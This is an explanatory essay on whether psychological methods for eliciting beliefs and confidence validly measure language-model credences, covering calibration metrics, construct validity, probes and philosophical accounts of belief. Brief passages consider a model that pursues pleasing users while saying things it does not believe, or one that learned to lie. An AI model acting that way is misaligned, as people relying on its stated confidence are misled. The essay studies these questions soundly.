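# Can methods from human judgment research validly measure machine beliefs?

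## What it means to measure a belief

Human judgment research is the part of psychology that studies how people estimate, predict and choose when they are unsure. Beliefs cannot be observed directly, so researchers in this field have developed procedures for drawing them out of people, such as rating scales, counts, ranges and bets. Using such a procedure is called elicitation. In the 2020s, psychologists and computer scientists began to apply the same procedures to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to describe the results in the same terms, for example by calling a model overconfident or saying that it knows the limits of its knowledge.

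A belief, in the sense used here, is a state of taking something to be true, and it guides inference and choice. A credence is a degree of belief, which researchers express as a probability between 0 and 1. People have both, but whether a language model has either is an open question. Researchers developed the measurement procedures for people, before anyone had to consider that question.

### One question, four ways

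*The Trouble With Overconfidence* (Moore and Healy, 2008) uses the question "How long is the Nile?" as an example. A researcher who wants more than an estimate can get it in several ways.

- Ask for an estimate and a confidence rating: how likely is it that your figure is within 500 km of the truth? The rating should reveal the respondent's credence in one particular answer.
- Ask twenty questions of this sort, then ask how many of the twenty estimates came within 500 km. The count should reveal what the respondent believes about their own performance.
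- Ask for a 90% interval, a low and a high figure with a 90% chance of having the true length between them. Its width should reveal how much uncertainty surrounds the estimate.
- Ask for the probability that the Nile is longer than 7,000 km, and score the reply for accuracy. The score gives the respondent a reason to report their actual credence.

These measures all assume that a person has a single underlying state of belief. Suppose a person's uncertainty about the length of the Nile follows a bell curve centred on 6,500 km, with 90% of it between 5,500 and 7,500 km. Then their confidence that 6,500 km is within 500 km of the truth has to be about 59%, and their probability that the river is longer than 7,000 km about 21%. If they are equally unsure about all twenty questions, they should expect about 12 good answers. If a respondent gives that interval but claims to be 95% sure of being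 within 500 km, either one of the measures is faulty or the assumption of a single state is wrong.

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models a person's sex and minimum age, then asked them to guess the age at death and state the probability that the guess would fall within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables supply the correct probability for every such question. For a question about the length of the Nile, we can look up the answer but not the correct degree of confidence in a guess.

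### How a language model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software draws one token from that distribution, adds it to the text and runs the model again until the answer is complete. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens. When the draw is partly random, the same question can yield 6,650 km on one run and 6,800 km on the next.

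*Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (Steyvers and Peters, 2025) divides measures of a model's confidence into implicit and explicit. The implicit measures include token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to a piece of text such as the letter B in a multiple-choice question, and sampling agreement, which is the share of repeated answers that agree in meaning. The explicit measure is verbal confidence, which is what the model writes when asked how sure it is. In another method, researchers ask the model whether its own answer is true and use the probability of the token "true" as the measure of confidence. The paper classes this method as implicit because the researcher works out the confidence and the model never states it. Researchers can also train an internal probe, a simple classifier that reads some quantity from the model's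 activations, the numbers it computes on the way from input to output.

When a model writes "I am 90% sure", the "90" is also a token drawn from a distribution, and nothing in the mechanism forces it to equal the probability the model gave to its answer earlier. Token probability also depends on wording, so it is split between equivalent answers such as "6,650 km" and "about 6,650 kilometres". Many current models write out their reasoning first, and the final answer can then have a token probability close to 1 simply because the answer already appears in the reasoning.

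The first stage of training teaches a model to predict text. Post-training then shapes how it answers users, largely by rewarding the answers that human raters or automatic graders prefer. Steyvers and Peters suggest this may be why models so rarely express doubt, since raters tend to mark down answers that contain uncertainty. If they are right, post-training changes how much doubt a model expresses, and it could do so without changing how the model selects its answer.

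A model's only record of earlier questions is also the text in its context, so on question 20 it has no record of the first nineteen unless someone includes them. A person who hears the same question twice remembers the first time and may repeat their answer to look consistent. A researcher can avoid that problem with a model by asking the question a thousand times in separate contexts. But "how many of the twenty did you get right?" becomes two different tasks, depending on whether the twenty answers are in the context.

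### What counts as evidence of validity

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its users say it measures. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) gave the idea its classic statement, focusing on tests that have no adequate standard to check them against. To find out whether a multiple-choice spelling test can replace dictation, researchers can give both and compare the results. An anxiety test has no comparable standard, so researchers instead use theory to specify what should and should not be associated with anxiety, then check whether the test scores fit that pattern.

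Their illustration is an imaginary test X, which correlates at .50 with how much students' palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. X could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. But it also correlates at .45 with fraternity brothers' ratings of tenseness and at .68 with an existing anxiety scale, and hardly at all with social class or vocational aims. Together, these results make ambition look like a poor explanation.

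Credence, like anxiety, has no external criterion against which to check a measurement of it. This is easy to miss because judgment research can check a respondent's estimates against facts, such as the actual length of the Nile. That comparison shows whether the estimate was right, but not whether the respondent really was 90% sure of it. If someone honestly reports feeling 90% sure of their answers and is right half the time, the report accurately measures a poorly calibrated credence.

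Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned Cronbach and Meehl's advice into a procedure. Researchers measure several properties, each by several methods, and correlate all the measures with one another. Different measures of the same property should agree, which is convergent validity. They should also agree more closely than measures of different properties do, even when those share a method, which is discriminant validity. Many tests fail this second requirement. In 1934 data that Campbell and Fiske revisited, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates for courtesy and for honesty correlated at .74. Their courtesy ratings correlated at only .13 with a word-association test of courtesy, which suggests that the ratings had little to do with courtesy in particular.

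On this view, every score reflects both the property being measured and the method used to measure it. Cronbach and Meehl mention a reasoning test whose results depended heavily on a habit of choosing "probably true" over "certainly true", whatever the item said. A model that wrote "95%" after nearly everything would show a similar habit.

Campbell and Fiske also put reliability and validity on one scale, defining reliability as agreement between nearly identical methods and validity as agreement between very different ones. By that standard, asking a model for its confidence out of 100 and then again as a probability from 0 to 1 mostly tests reliability. Comparing the stated number with agreement among its sampled answers is a better test of validity, though both measures come from the same network. A discriminant check also needs a rival property, such as how familiar the question looks,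 to test whether the number tracks the model's confidence in this answer more closely than it tracks that property.

A credence should also affect behaviour outside the questionnaire. Someone who is 90% sure about the Nile should accept bets that someone who is 55% sure refuses, and has less reason to look the answer up. A measure has predictive validity to the extent that it predicts such behaviour. (Cronbach and Meehl use the term more loosely, for any later outcome the tester cares about.) Researchers who work with animals have little evidence besides behaviour. Steyvers and Peters cite experiments in which rats showed their confidence in a decision by how long they would wait for a food reward, in patterns that matched the explicit confidence reports of humans and monkeys.

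Validity also depends on how the answer is produced. Cronbach and Meehl observe that if most errors on a mathematics test come from misreading the questions, a low score indicates something other than weak mathematical ability. Psychologists now call evidence about how people arrive at their answers "evidence from response processes", and *Validity evidence based on response processes* (Padilla and Benítez, 2014) describes how the profession's testing standards came to recognise it explicitly. For a model, researchers need to know whether the number it writes depends on whatever made its answer likely, or on what people usually write after a question of that kind. They can examine a model's internals and intervene on them in ways that no one could try on a person. They gain much less from asking the model how it arrived at the number, because its explanation is more output from the same process.

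Comparing people with models also requires measurement invariance, the condition that a score means the same thing across groups, formats or occasions. When a nurse and a chatbot both say 80%, the comparison assumes that equal credences would have produced equal numbers. Invariance can fail even among people. According to Cronbach and Meehl, scores that change when the instruction changes from "tell the truth" to "make yourself look good to an employer" set an upper limit on a test's validity. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, adds that many validity conditions depend on who takes the test. Decades of validation on human respondents therefore do not automatically apply to models. For instance, the items of a psychological test may have been in a model's training data, in which case the model's score may reflect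 memory.

### Does the property have to exist?

Psychologists agree on most of these checks but disagree about what the checks establish. The three main accounts differ on whether the property being measured has to be real.

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004) defend a causal account in *The concept of validity*, on which a test is valid if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the scores. If the attribute doesn't exist, the test isn't valid, however strong the correlations. Hood (2009) argues in *Validity in Psychological Testing and Scientific Realism* that tests can be valid in this sense only if some version of scientific realism is true, roughly the view that the unobservable things in good theories exist.

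The inferential account, which comes from the psychometricians Samuel Messick and Michael Kane, treats validity as a property of the conclusions people draw from a test rather than of the test itself. For example, a hospital that sends a doctor every machine answer with a confidence below 70% needs evidence that the cut-off works, but it doesn't need a theory about whether the number reflects a credence.

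Cronbach and Meehl argue that a property gets its meaning from its place in a "nomological network", a web of laws that connect it to other properties and to things one can observe. A test is valid to the extent that its correlations match those implied by the network. This account also doesn't require the property to exist apart from its role in the network.

Freiesleben recommends the nomological account for language models. Freiesleben argues that it is unclear what it would mean for a model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in the relevant patterns, and that research into models' internal mechanisms has mostly isolated narrow things, such as a particular landmark or the operation of addition. Freiesleben also argues that the inferential account doesn't specify well enough what the property is, and addresses an objection from Borsboom and colleagues that psychology's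 nomological networks are too loose to single out any one property.

Confidence is a good test case for that objection. If some quantity inside a model tracked how familiar a question looks, it could well rise with accuracy, sampling agreement and readiness to answer, and those relations are most of what the web specifies about confidence. Freiesleben replies that the looseness is a practical limit, because psychologists struggle to test the same people on many properties, whereas another test on the same model is easy to run. That seems right, but extra tests help only if they include some where familiarity and confidence predict different results.

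Which account is appropriate depends on what someone wants to claim. The inferential account is enough for the hospital. But "This model believes that the Nile is about 6,650 km long" says that the model has a state that guides its inferences and choices. Guiding is a causal notion, so the claim has to meet the causal account's conditions. Correlations are still useful evidence for such a claim. Freiesleben points out that if a real state causes the scores, systematic correlations will be among the observable consequences, so their absence would count against the existence of that state.

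### Scoring confidence against the truth

Most studies of confidence, in people and in models, start by comparing it with accuracy. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the share of answers that are right. If a respondent is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. Discrimination is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. A respondent can be well calibrated but discriminate poorly, or the reverse.

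The usual summary of calibration in computer science is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, ignore its sign, and average the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of answers:

ECE = Σ (n_m / N) × |accuracy_m − confidence_m|

Here n_m is the number of answers in bin m, and N is the total number of answers. Michael and colleagues use ten equal bins and an eleventh for answers with exactly 100% confidence. Because ECE doesn't show whether confidence is too high or too low, they also report overconfidence, which is average confidence minus accuracy.

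The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, and 1 is perfect. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better, and both calibration and discrimination affect them.

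Three forecasters each answer the same twenty multiple-choice questions and get 12 right.

| Forecaster | Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% on every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| B | 90% on ten answers (9 right), 30% on ten (3 right) | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| C | 99% on the 12 right answers, 95% on the 8 wrong ones | 0.37 | 1.00 | 0.36 |

Forecaster A is perfectly calibrated but cannot tell a right answer from a wrong one, while C can tell them apart every time but is wildly overconfident. A is the awkward case for measuring belief, because its ECE of zero could come from a person who knows their track record but has no feeling for which answers are shaky, or from a one-line program that prints "60%".

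Steyvers and Peters warn that AUROC depends partly on task accuracy, so a respondent can appear to have better insight into what they know just because they know more. This matters a great deal when one respondent is a person and the other is a model trained on much of the internet.

### Three kinds of overconfidence

Moore and Healy distinguish three meanings of "overconfident." Overestimation is thinking you did better than you did, like a student who believes they got five answers out of ten right but got three. Overplacement is thinking you did better than other people when you did not. Overprecision is being too certain that your answer is right, which usually shows up as intervals that are too narrow.

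The most popular method, asking people how confident they are in each answer, cannot distinguish overestimation from overprecision. If someone is too sure of their answer to whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, they are overestimating their performance on that item and are also too certain of a fact about absinthe, and no reply could separate the two. About 74% of the overestimation studies that Moore and Healy counted measured confidence this way. Asking people how many of twenty questions they got right works better, because someone can be far too certain that they did badly, which is overprecision without overestimation. The figures now common for language models, which subtract accuracy from average confidence, have the same problem as the item-by-item method.

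The three kinds of overconfidence also don't rise and fall together. On hard tasks, people overestimate their scores but think they did worse than others, and both errors reverse on easy tasks. Moore and Healy explain this pattern by imperfect information, without assuming vanity. For example, someone might expect to get 10 out of 20 on a quiz that turns out to be easy. Afterward they feel they got 16, which is correct, but they know such feelings are unreliable, so they estimate 14. They know even less about how everyone else did, so they guess 12 for them. They have reasoned sensibly, yet they have underestimated their own score and overplaced themselves relative to others. A researcher who wants to measure overplacement in a model first has to decide whom to compare it with.

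### Accuracy, sincerity and existence

If a respondent reports 90% confidence in an answer, the report is accurate if about nine in ten answers given at that confidence are right. It is sincere if it matches the respondent's credence, or degree of belief, but the respondent may not have one.

Having a credence, reporting it sincerely and being accurate are different things, even in ordinary cases. Someone who feels 90% sure, says so, and is right half the time is sincere but inaccurate. A consultant who is certain of an answer but says "perhaps 60%" to be safe has a credence and misreports it. A one-line program that prints "60%" can be accurate without having a credence, and it would make little sense to call it sincere or insincere.

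Expected calibration error (ECE) and related metrics help assess the accuracy of reported beliefs. Incentives can encourage sincerity. Under a proper scoring rule, a respondent who wants the best expected score does best by reporting its credence. Judgment researchers never needed to test whether their respondents had beliefs, because they studied people and could take that for granted. Whether their methods validly measure a machine's beliefs therefore depends mostly on whether the machine has beliefs and reports them sincerely, but most of the published numbers measure accuracy. Researchers also have to define what would count as a belief in a language model before they can look for one.

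## What could count as a language model's belief

The question "How sure are you that the Nile is longer than the Amazon?" can measure the same thing in a person and a model only if the model has something like a person's degree of belief, or credence. The five main candidates are the probability of the tokens in the model's answer, the agreement among its repeated answers, the confidence it states, a representation inside the network, and a disposition to act as if the Nile were longer. Each resembles a credence in some respects but can differ from one in others.

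### Whether researchers mean it literally

Keeling and Street (2024) argue in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models* that scientists who describe a model as "70% confident" generally mean it literally, not as shorthand. They also argue that it is plausible but unproven that models have credences, or degrees of belief, and that the usual techniques for measuring credences may fail to track them even if they exist.

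They defend the literal reading, which requires the credence to exist, by ruling out two alternatives. The statement isn't shorthand for a next-token probability, because scientists attribute confidence in all sorts of propositions, not only in which word comes next. Nor does it mean only that the model can supply a usefully calibrated number, because many of the researchers involved want models to be honest about their own confidence, and some point out that a model could be well calibrated just by imitating a calibrated person. That worry makes sense only if the model has a real confidence to be honest about. This evidence comes from what certain teams wrote about their aims, so it doesn't cover an engineer who just wants a number that flags bad answers.

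Keeling and Street take a degree of confidence to be a psychologically real state, the same kind that people have, which works together with desires to cause behaviour. The best argument they find that language models have such states is an inference to the best explanation. A model can navigate an environment through text commands and then describe the layout, perhaps because it has degrees of confidence about where things are. But it might instead have learned statistical patterns in language that are good enough for the task. Probes offer some support, since they can predict better than chance from a model's activations whether a statement is true. Keeling and Street reply that probes would also work if the model had desires whose strength happened to correlate with truth, and that a marker for true and false is not the same as a degree of confidence.

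### Token probability

Token probability has the right form for a credence. It lies between 0 and 1, exists for any question, and can be measured without relying on what the model says it believes. But it is a prediction about text. After "Members of the Flat Earth Society believe that the Earth is", a good model should give "flat" a high probability regardless of what shape it believes the Earth is.

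Asking a direct question avoids that problem but leaves another. Probabilities belong to tokens and credences belong to propositions, so researchers need a rule for getting from one to the other, which Keeling and Street call a bridge principle. The simplest rule equates the model's credence with the probability of "Yes". That undercounts, because "sure" and "absolutely" are also ways of agreeing. Adding up all the affirmative tokens is better, but the model also gives some probability to irrelevant tokens (their examples are "triangle" and "Basingstoke"), so "yes" and "no" won't sum to 1. The obvious repair is to leave out the irrelevant tokens and divide:

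credence in p = P(assent) / (P(assent) + P(dissent))

Keeling and Street also reject this rule, because it discards "probably", "perhaps" and "unsure", which, unlike "triangle", express an attitude to the proposition. They see no obvious way to put a 70% probability of "Yes" and a 12% probability of "probably" on a single scale.

In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) define a model's credence as the same ratio. They ask "Is it the case that p?" and count every token sequence that expresses assent or dissent, including phrases such as "I couldn't agree more", though they think "yes" and "no" alone may be close enough in practice. They deliberately exclude hedged answers such as "I am quite sure that p", which in their view combine p with a comment on the speaker's own state. A rational speaker's comment should match their credence, and researchers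 can't test whether it does if the comment was used in defining the credence.

That is a good reason to keep the two apart, but it means that hedged answers don't count towards the model's credence. Suppose a model gives 36% to assent, 4% to dissent, 50% to "probably" and 10% to everything else. Its credence is 0.36 / 0.40, or 90%, and the 50% on "probably" has no effect. The definition therefore works poorly for a model that has learned to hedge in post-training.

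Paraphrase is a problem for any of these rules. A model can assign "Yes" different probabilities after "Did Fincher direct *Fight Club*?" and "Is it true that Fincher directed *Fight Club*?", even though both questions are about the same proposition. Each rule would then give the model two credences in that proposition, and choosing one wording to define its credence would be arbitrary.

### Sampling agreement

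Sampling agreement gets around varied wording in the answers. A model that answers "the Nile" 95 times out of 100 also seems more settled than one that does so 55 times. Keeling and Street's objection is that the user can change the count without touching the model. The network gives each token k a raw score x_k, and software turns the scores into probabilities at a temperature T:

p_k = exp(x_k / T) / Σ exp(x_i / T)

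Suppose a model assigns "Nile" a probability of 80% and "Amazon" 20% at a temperature of 1. At 0.5, "Nile" rises to 94%, and at 2 it falls to 67%. Another common setting, top-p sampling, samples only from the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold. With a threshold of 0.75 and a temperature of 1, the model would answer "Nile" every time. A belief stored in the model's weights would be the same in all four cases.

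Keeling and Street propose sampling from the full distribution at a temperature of 1, the usual value in training. This works well for a model trained only to predict text. It is less convincing for a chatbot, because post-training has reshaped the distribution for other purposes, so a temperature of 1 no longer gives the model's best estimate of how text continues.

Even with ideal settings, agreement between repeated answers is not the same as credence. Someone who is 60% sure that the Nile is longer, and who forgets each time that they have heard the question before, could answer "the Nile" 100% of the time because it is the better guess. Someone repeatedly asked to name a river in Africa might answer the Nile, the Congo and the Niger while having no doubt that all three are there.

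### The report itself

A stated confidence is about the proposition itself, so no bridge principle is needed to connect the two, and with people it is often the best evidence available. Keeling and Street object that a model's report is randomly sampled, so a single report can't directly indicate a credence. Many reports might be better evidence. If nearly all of a hundred answers fall between 93% and 97%, the model is plausibly about 95% sure. Keeling and Street allow that people's reports may vary around their credences in much the same way.

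Training on human text would teach a model to produce plausible statements of confidence whether or not it had any confidence. Keeling and Street set self-reports aside for roughly this reason when they ask whether model credences exist. Randomness seems to be a lesser problem, since setting the temperature to zero makes a model repeat essentially the same number but gives no more reason to trust that number.

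Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) go further in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, arguing that words have literal meaning only if they are produced with certain intentions, and that models can't plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, a model that produces "I am 90% sure" isn't reporting anything, so its output can't be sincere or insincere. The output could still be informative, as the width of a tree ring is about rainfall.

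Most of the individual sceptical objections concern noise, settings and wording, which also affect measurement in people. Psychologists manage these problems by averaging, standardising the procedure and varying the questions. Keeling and Street still object that no mechanism guarantees that a model's credences show up in its answers. Anxiety tests have no such guarantee either, but psychologists already know that people get anxious. With a model, researchers have to use patterns of correlation to show both that the credence exists and that the test measures it, which is a lot to infer from such evidence.

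Agreement between methods is also weaker evidence than it would be if the methods were independent. The weights, prompt and temperature determine the token probabilities, which determine how often each answer and each stated confidence appears. One distortion can therefore affect all three measures, however closely they agree in experiments.

### Looking inside the model

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, the philosophers Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) recommend looking for beliefs in the network itself. They look for an internal representation of truth, meaning a mechanism that labels a sentence as true or false, or assigns it a level of confidence, and that the model uses to generate text. Carrying the information isn't enough. Hofweber and colleagues remark that tracks in the snow carry information about the local wildlife without the snow knowing anything about it.

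Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for calling a representation belief-like: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. All four are matters of degree.

Accuracy means that what a probe decodes should mostly be true, on questions where the model ought to know the answer. Herrmann and Levinstein require it because one reason to attribute beliefs to a model is that true beliefs would explain why it performs so well. They considered requiring only reasonable beliefs, which would be fairer to a model trained on misleading text, but decided that reasonableness was too hard to test. High accuracy can also mislead. In earlier work, they re-examined probes that other researchers had trained on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France". On a set of common facts, the probes were right more than 80% of the time. When they added negated statements such as "Paris is not the capital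 of France", the figure fell to between 40% and 60%. The probes had picked up something other than truth that went along with it in the original statements.

Coherence requires the probe's readings to be consistent with each other. If the probe finds strong belief that Paris is in France, it should find strong disbelief that Paris is not in France. "The cup is to the right of the dog" should get the same reading as "the dog is to the left of the cup". The method should also work on sentences joined by "and" or "or". Coherence isn't sufficient either, because a representation of what most Westerners believe could pass many of the same checks.

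Uniformity means that the same decoding method works across subjects, for cities as well as for numbers. Herrmann and Levinstein call this a pragmatic requirement. A model might track truth differently in different subjects, but then nobody could read its beliefs in a new subject, where a reading would be most useful. They mention weak evidence against uniformity from Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark, who found that the direction marking truth in a model's activations seemed to differ even between positively and negatively phrased statements about cities.

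The use criterion is closest to the ordinary idea of a belief, because it requires the model to rely on the representation. Suppose a model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella rather than a newspaper. A researcher then shifts the activations that encode "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards false. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation.

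Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models against all four criteria. Large models did well on accuracy, and steering activations along the probes' directions reliably changed the models' behavior. Probes trained on diverse data found truth directions that held across domains. This is far better evidence than Herrmann and Levinstein had, but coherence was only moderate. Although a rough marker of true and false can still guide a model's answers well, incoherent degrees of belief are hard to treat as probabilities, which is a problem for measuring credences.

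Findings also depend on the instrument. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) used two kinds of probe to predict DeepSeek-R1's final answers to multiple-choice questions. A probe that could give different weights to different parts of the text was right 88% of the time, and a simple linear probe 32%. Because a more powerful probe might compute the answer itself rather than detect it in the model, the researchers also trained one on random labels. It did no better than chance, which suggests that the successful probe detected information already in the model. The linear probe's failure alone would have been poor evidence that the model contained no such information.

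If beliefs are internal representations, a question about a model's confidence is valid when the representation causes the confidence that the model states. Researchers can check this by changing the representation and seeing whether the stated confidence changes too.

### When coherence is a fair demand

Hofweber and colleagues grant, for the sake of argument, that models represent the world, and ask what would make such a representation a belief. They add a condition that no probe can check, which is that the representation must have truth as its standard of correctness. If you aren't the head chef at a French restaurant, there is nothing wrong with imagining that you are, but it is a mistake to believe it.

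A model that has only learned to predict text does not meet this condition, because its internal states fulfill their function if they help it match the training data, even if they misrepresent the world. Hofweber and colleagues think truth can become part of that function when developers train a model to be truthful, give it perception through a camera, or deliberately choose true text for its training. They concede that human raters reward answers that the raters believe are true, which may not be close enough to rewarding true answers.

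Hofweber and colleagues apply the same reasoning to coherence. The internet contradicts itself, so a model that learned it faithfully would too, and there is no reason to demand coherence from it. They argue that a model that aims at truth should be coherent, relying on a result by the philosopher James Joyce. Suppose the model's credence is 0.6 that the Nile is longer than the Amazon and also 0.6 that it isn't. Whichever is true, the squared errors are 0.16 and 0.36, for a total of 0.52. Credences of 0.5 and 0.5 would give a total of 0.50, so they are more accurate in both cases. Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate whatever the truth is. Hofweber and colleagues don't extend the demand to changes of belief over time, because they think it is unclear what would count as evidence for a language model.

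An incoherent chatbot is therefore hard to interpret, because it may be failing to find the truth or it may have successfully learned incoherent text. Their account also implies, oddly, that of two models with identical weights, one could have beliefs and the other lack them because they were trained differently. No elicitation procedure could tell the models apart, since they would answer every question identically. Their measure also captures only what they call revealed belief, so it would fail for a model that had learned to lie.

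### Belief as the best explanation of behaviour

Lederman and Mahowald (2024) define interpretationism as the view that a system has beliefs, desires and intentions if and only if the hypothesis that it has them explains its behaviour well. The view doesn't require any particular internal mechanism. The candidate for a language model's belief is then its disposition to act, including how it tends to answer questions.

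Dispositions are a strong candidate for a model's beliefs, because guiding choice is part of what a belief is. Models once offered little to observe except text, but Goldstein and Levinstein, in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, describe coding agents that break a goal into steps, write and test code, and try again when a plan fails. It is natural to explain this behavior by what the agent believes about the code and what it is trying to achieve. But a single disposition can mislead, since an agent that reruns a test may doubt that its fix worked or may be following an instruction to run the tests after every change.

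Wilder observes in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that any behaviour makes sense given sufficiently bizarre beliefs and preferences. Interpreters therefore need a standard for what a rational agent would do. Smolin and Wilder (2026) built a test on this idea in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They infer one number from some of a model's responses to a case and use it to predict the model's other responses, allowing only simple relations between the number and each response. The method worked well for the most capable models, though they accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that models have beliefs.

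Some philosophers think the interpretationist standard is too easy to meet. Even a thermometer's behaviour fits the hypothesis that it believes the room is warm. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) distinguishes pure interpretationism, on which fitting such a description is enough for belief, from a supplemented version that adds background conditions and could exclude the thermometer. DeVita argues in *How Should We Interpret Large Language Models?* that interpretivism, his name for the view, attributes too many mental states to artificial systems.

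Goldstein and Levinstein are more worried about instability. A small change in the prompt can change a model's behaviour a great deal, which makes it hard to attribute one set of beliefs to the model. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation creates a separate agent with its own beliefs, which raises the question of whether a belief belongs to the model or to a character it plays. Or perhaps the model has stable beliefs and a stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and sometimes says things it doesn't believe. On the second reply, the model would have beliefs, but its answers to a questionnaire would no longer be a reliable guide to them.

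Interpretationists hold that no single question can establish a belief. For them, a stated probability of 90% is a valid measure of a model's credence to the extent that it fits a pattern of answers and choices that a 90% credence would explain. Agreement between measures is then part of what it means to have the credence. A representationalist would treat the same agreement as evidence of a hidden cause, and would want to find that cause.

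### The view that models have no beliefs

The best-known argument against model beliefs is that a language model only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for reproductive success, yet people track the truth in some domains. Goldstein and Levinstein add that some grasp of physics would help anyone predict the next word of a physics textbook. These replies defeat the argument, but they don't show that models have beliefs.

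A sceptic can also explain why talking to a chatbot feels like talking to something with beliefs. *Fictionalism about Chatbots* (Mallory, 2023) treats such conversations as a kind of make-believe. On that approach, "the model is 90% sure" would be like a statement about a character in a novel. It could be right or wrong within the story even though nobody is 90% sure of anything.

If models have no beliefs, then on the causal account none of these tools measures a machine's credence, however well calibrated the numbers are. This would not affect practical uses such as the hospital's cut-off.

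In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, Chalmers takes a middle position and describes the systems people talk to as quasi-agents with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires. Researchers can use these terms to study the states that organise a model's behaviour without first settling whether they are real beliefs. But comparing a model's quasi-credence with a person's credence would still require measurement invariance.

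## Confidence ratings in people and in language models

People tend to give confidence ratings that are too high, especially on hard questions, and so do language models. Despite this similarity, the ratings may not measure the same thing in both. That depends on how people and models produce their ratings, and on whether something with no beliefs could produce the same pattern.

### How people arrive at a rating

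Psychologists usually describe a rating as the product of two steps. A person gets some inner sense of how likely the answer is to be right, then translates it into a number on the scale. Merkle, in *The disutility of the hard-easy effect in choice confidence*, uses a simple model of the translation:

reported confidence = inner confidence + random error

The error is fairly large. Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000), in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research*, fitted a model of this kind to data from their own laboratory and estimated the variance of the error at 0.02, a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. Someone who is inwardly 75% sure would then report a figure between about 61% and 89% two times out of three.

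Some of the error comes from the scale itself. *Measurement errors in probability judgments* compared a 0-to-100 probability scale with two seven-point rating scales. People gave similar answers on all three, but the probability scale added more error than the other two. People also like round numbers, so someone who answers "75%" may mean 73% or 77%.

Researchers agree less about where the inner sense of confidence comes from. Steyvers and Peters describe one theory on which people feel sure when the candidate answers that come to mind agree with each other, and another on which they form a separate judgment about their first judgment. In experiments, the inner sense seems to be separate from the way people translate it into a rating. Feedback can make people's ratings less biased, but Steyvers and Peters report no evidence that it makes people better at telling their right answers from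 their wrong ones. We would expect this if feedback changes how people use the scale but not the inner sense. Further training can reduce a language model's bias and also make it better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, so the human division may not apply to language models.

### How a model arrives at a rating

A language model's confidence rating is text it generates, just like its answer. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026), a position paper, takes the sceptical view that a model has learned how people express confidence but not how often they are right when they express it.

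*Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026) traces confidence ratings back to the training data. For each rating, the study retrieved ten training examples worded like the question and answer and ten worded like the statement of confidence, then estimated how much each set had influenced the rating. If the second set has more influence, the model is relying on how people talk about confidence in general. Post-training increased the second set's relative influence in some models and decreased it in others, so it can't be assumed to tie ratings either more or less closely to the content.

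Some confidence ratings carry almost no information about whether an answer is right. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters gave near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they were right.

For larger models, however, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, found good evidence against the strongest version of the sceptical view. They showed Google's Gemma 3 27B a trivia question with the short answer it had given earlier, and asked for a confidence category. They changed the model's activations at the line break just after the answer, before the model had processed the request for a rating. Pushing those activations in a "high confidence" direction raised the rating, and pushing them the other way lowered it.

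Two further experiments narrowed down what the line break stores. When the researchers overwrote the answer's activations with averages, the rating fell to the lowest category. Restoring the original activations at the line break alone partly restored the rating. The researchers also copied the line-break activations from a question with a low rating into a question with a high one. The high rating fell, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Swaps between two questions with similar ratings did not shift the rating in a consistent direction.

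So the model computes something about its answer before anyone asks for a rating, and it uses this signal when it gives the rating. The signal also explained a good deal of the variation in ratings that token probabilities did not. The steering and copying experiments show the causal link that representational accounts of belief require, but the signal could still reflect how familiar the question and answer look together. The main experiments used answers a few words long and told the model not to reason first, which is not how people mostly use models now.

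### Eleven models and six sets of questions

The closest parallel to the human research is a study by Michael and colleagues, who include Don Moore, co-author of *The Trouble With Overconfidence*. They preregistered their main analyses. They tested eleven models from 2024 or 2025, including six chat models and five "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The six question sets were true-or-false trivia, science questions, logic puzzles from the US law school admission test, reading comprehension from the SAT, prewritten answers of which about half were deliberately false, and the lifespan task. On the multiple-choice sets, the model was prompted to reason briefly, pick an answer and give every option a probability. The prompt called for "an honest reflection of how likely you believe it is" that the answer is correct, wording that assumes the model has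 beliefs.

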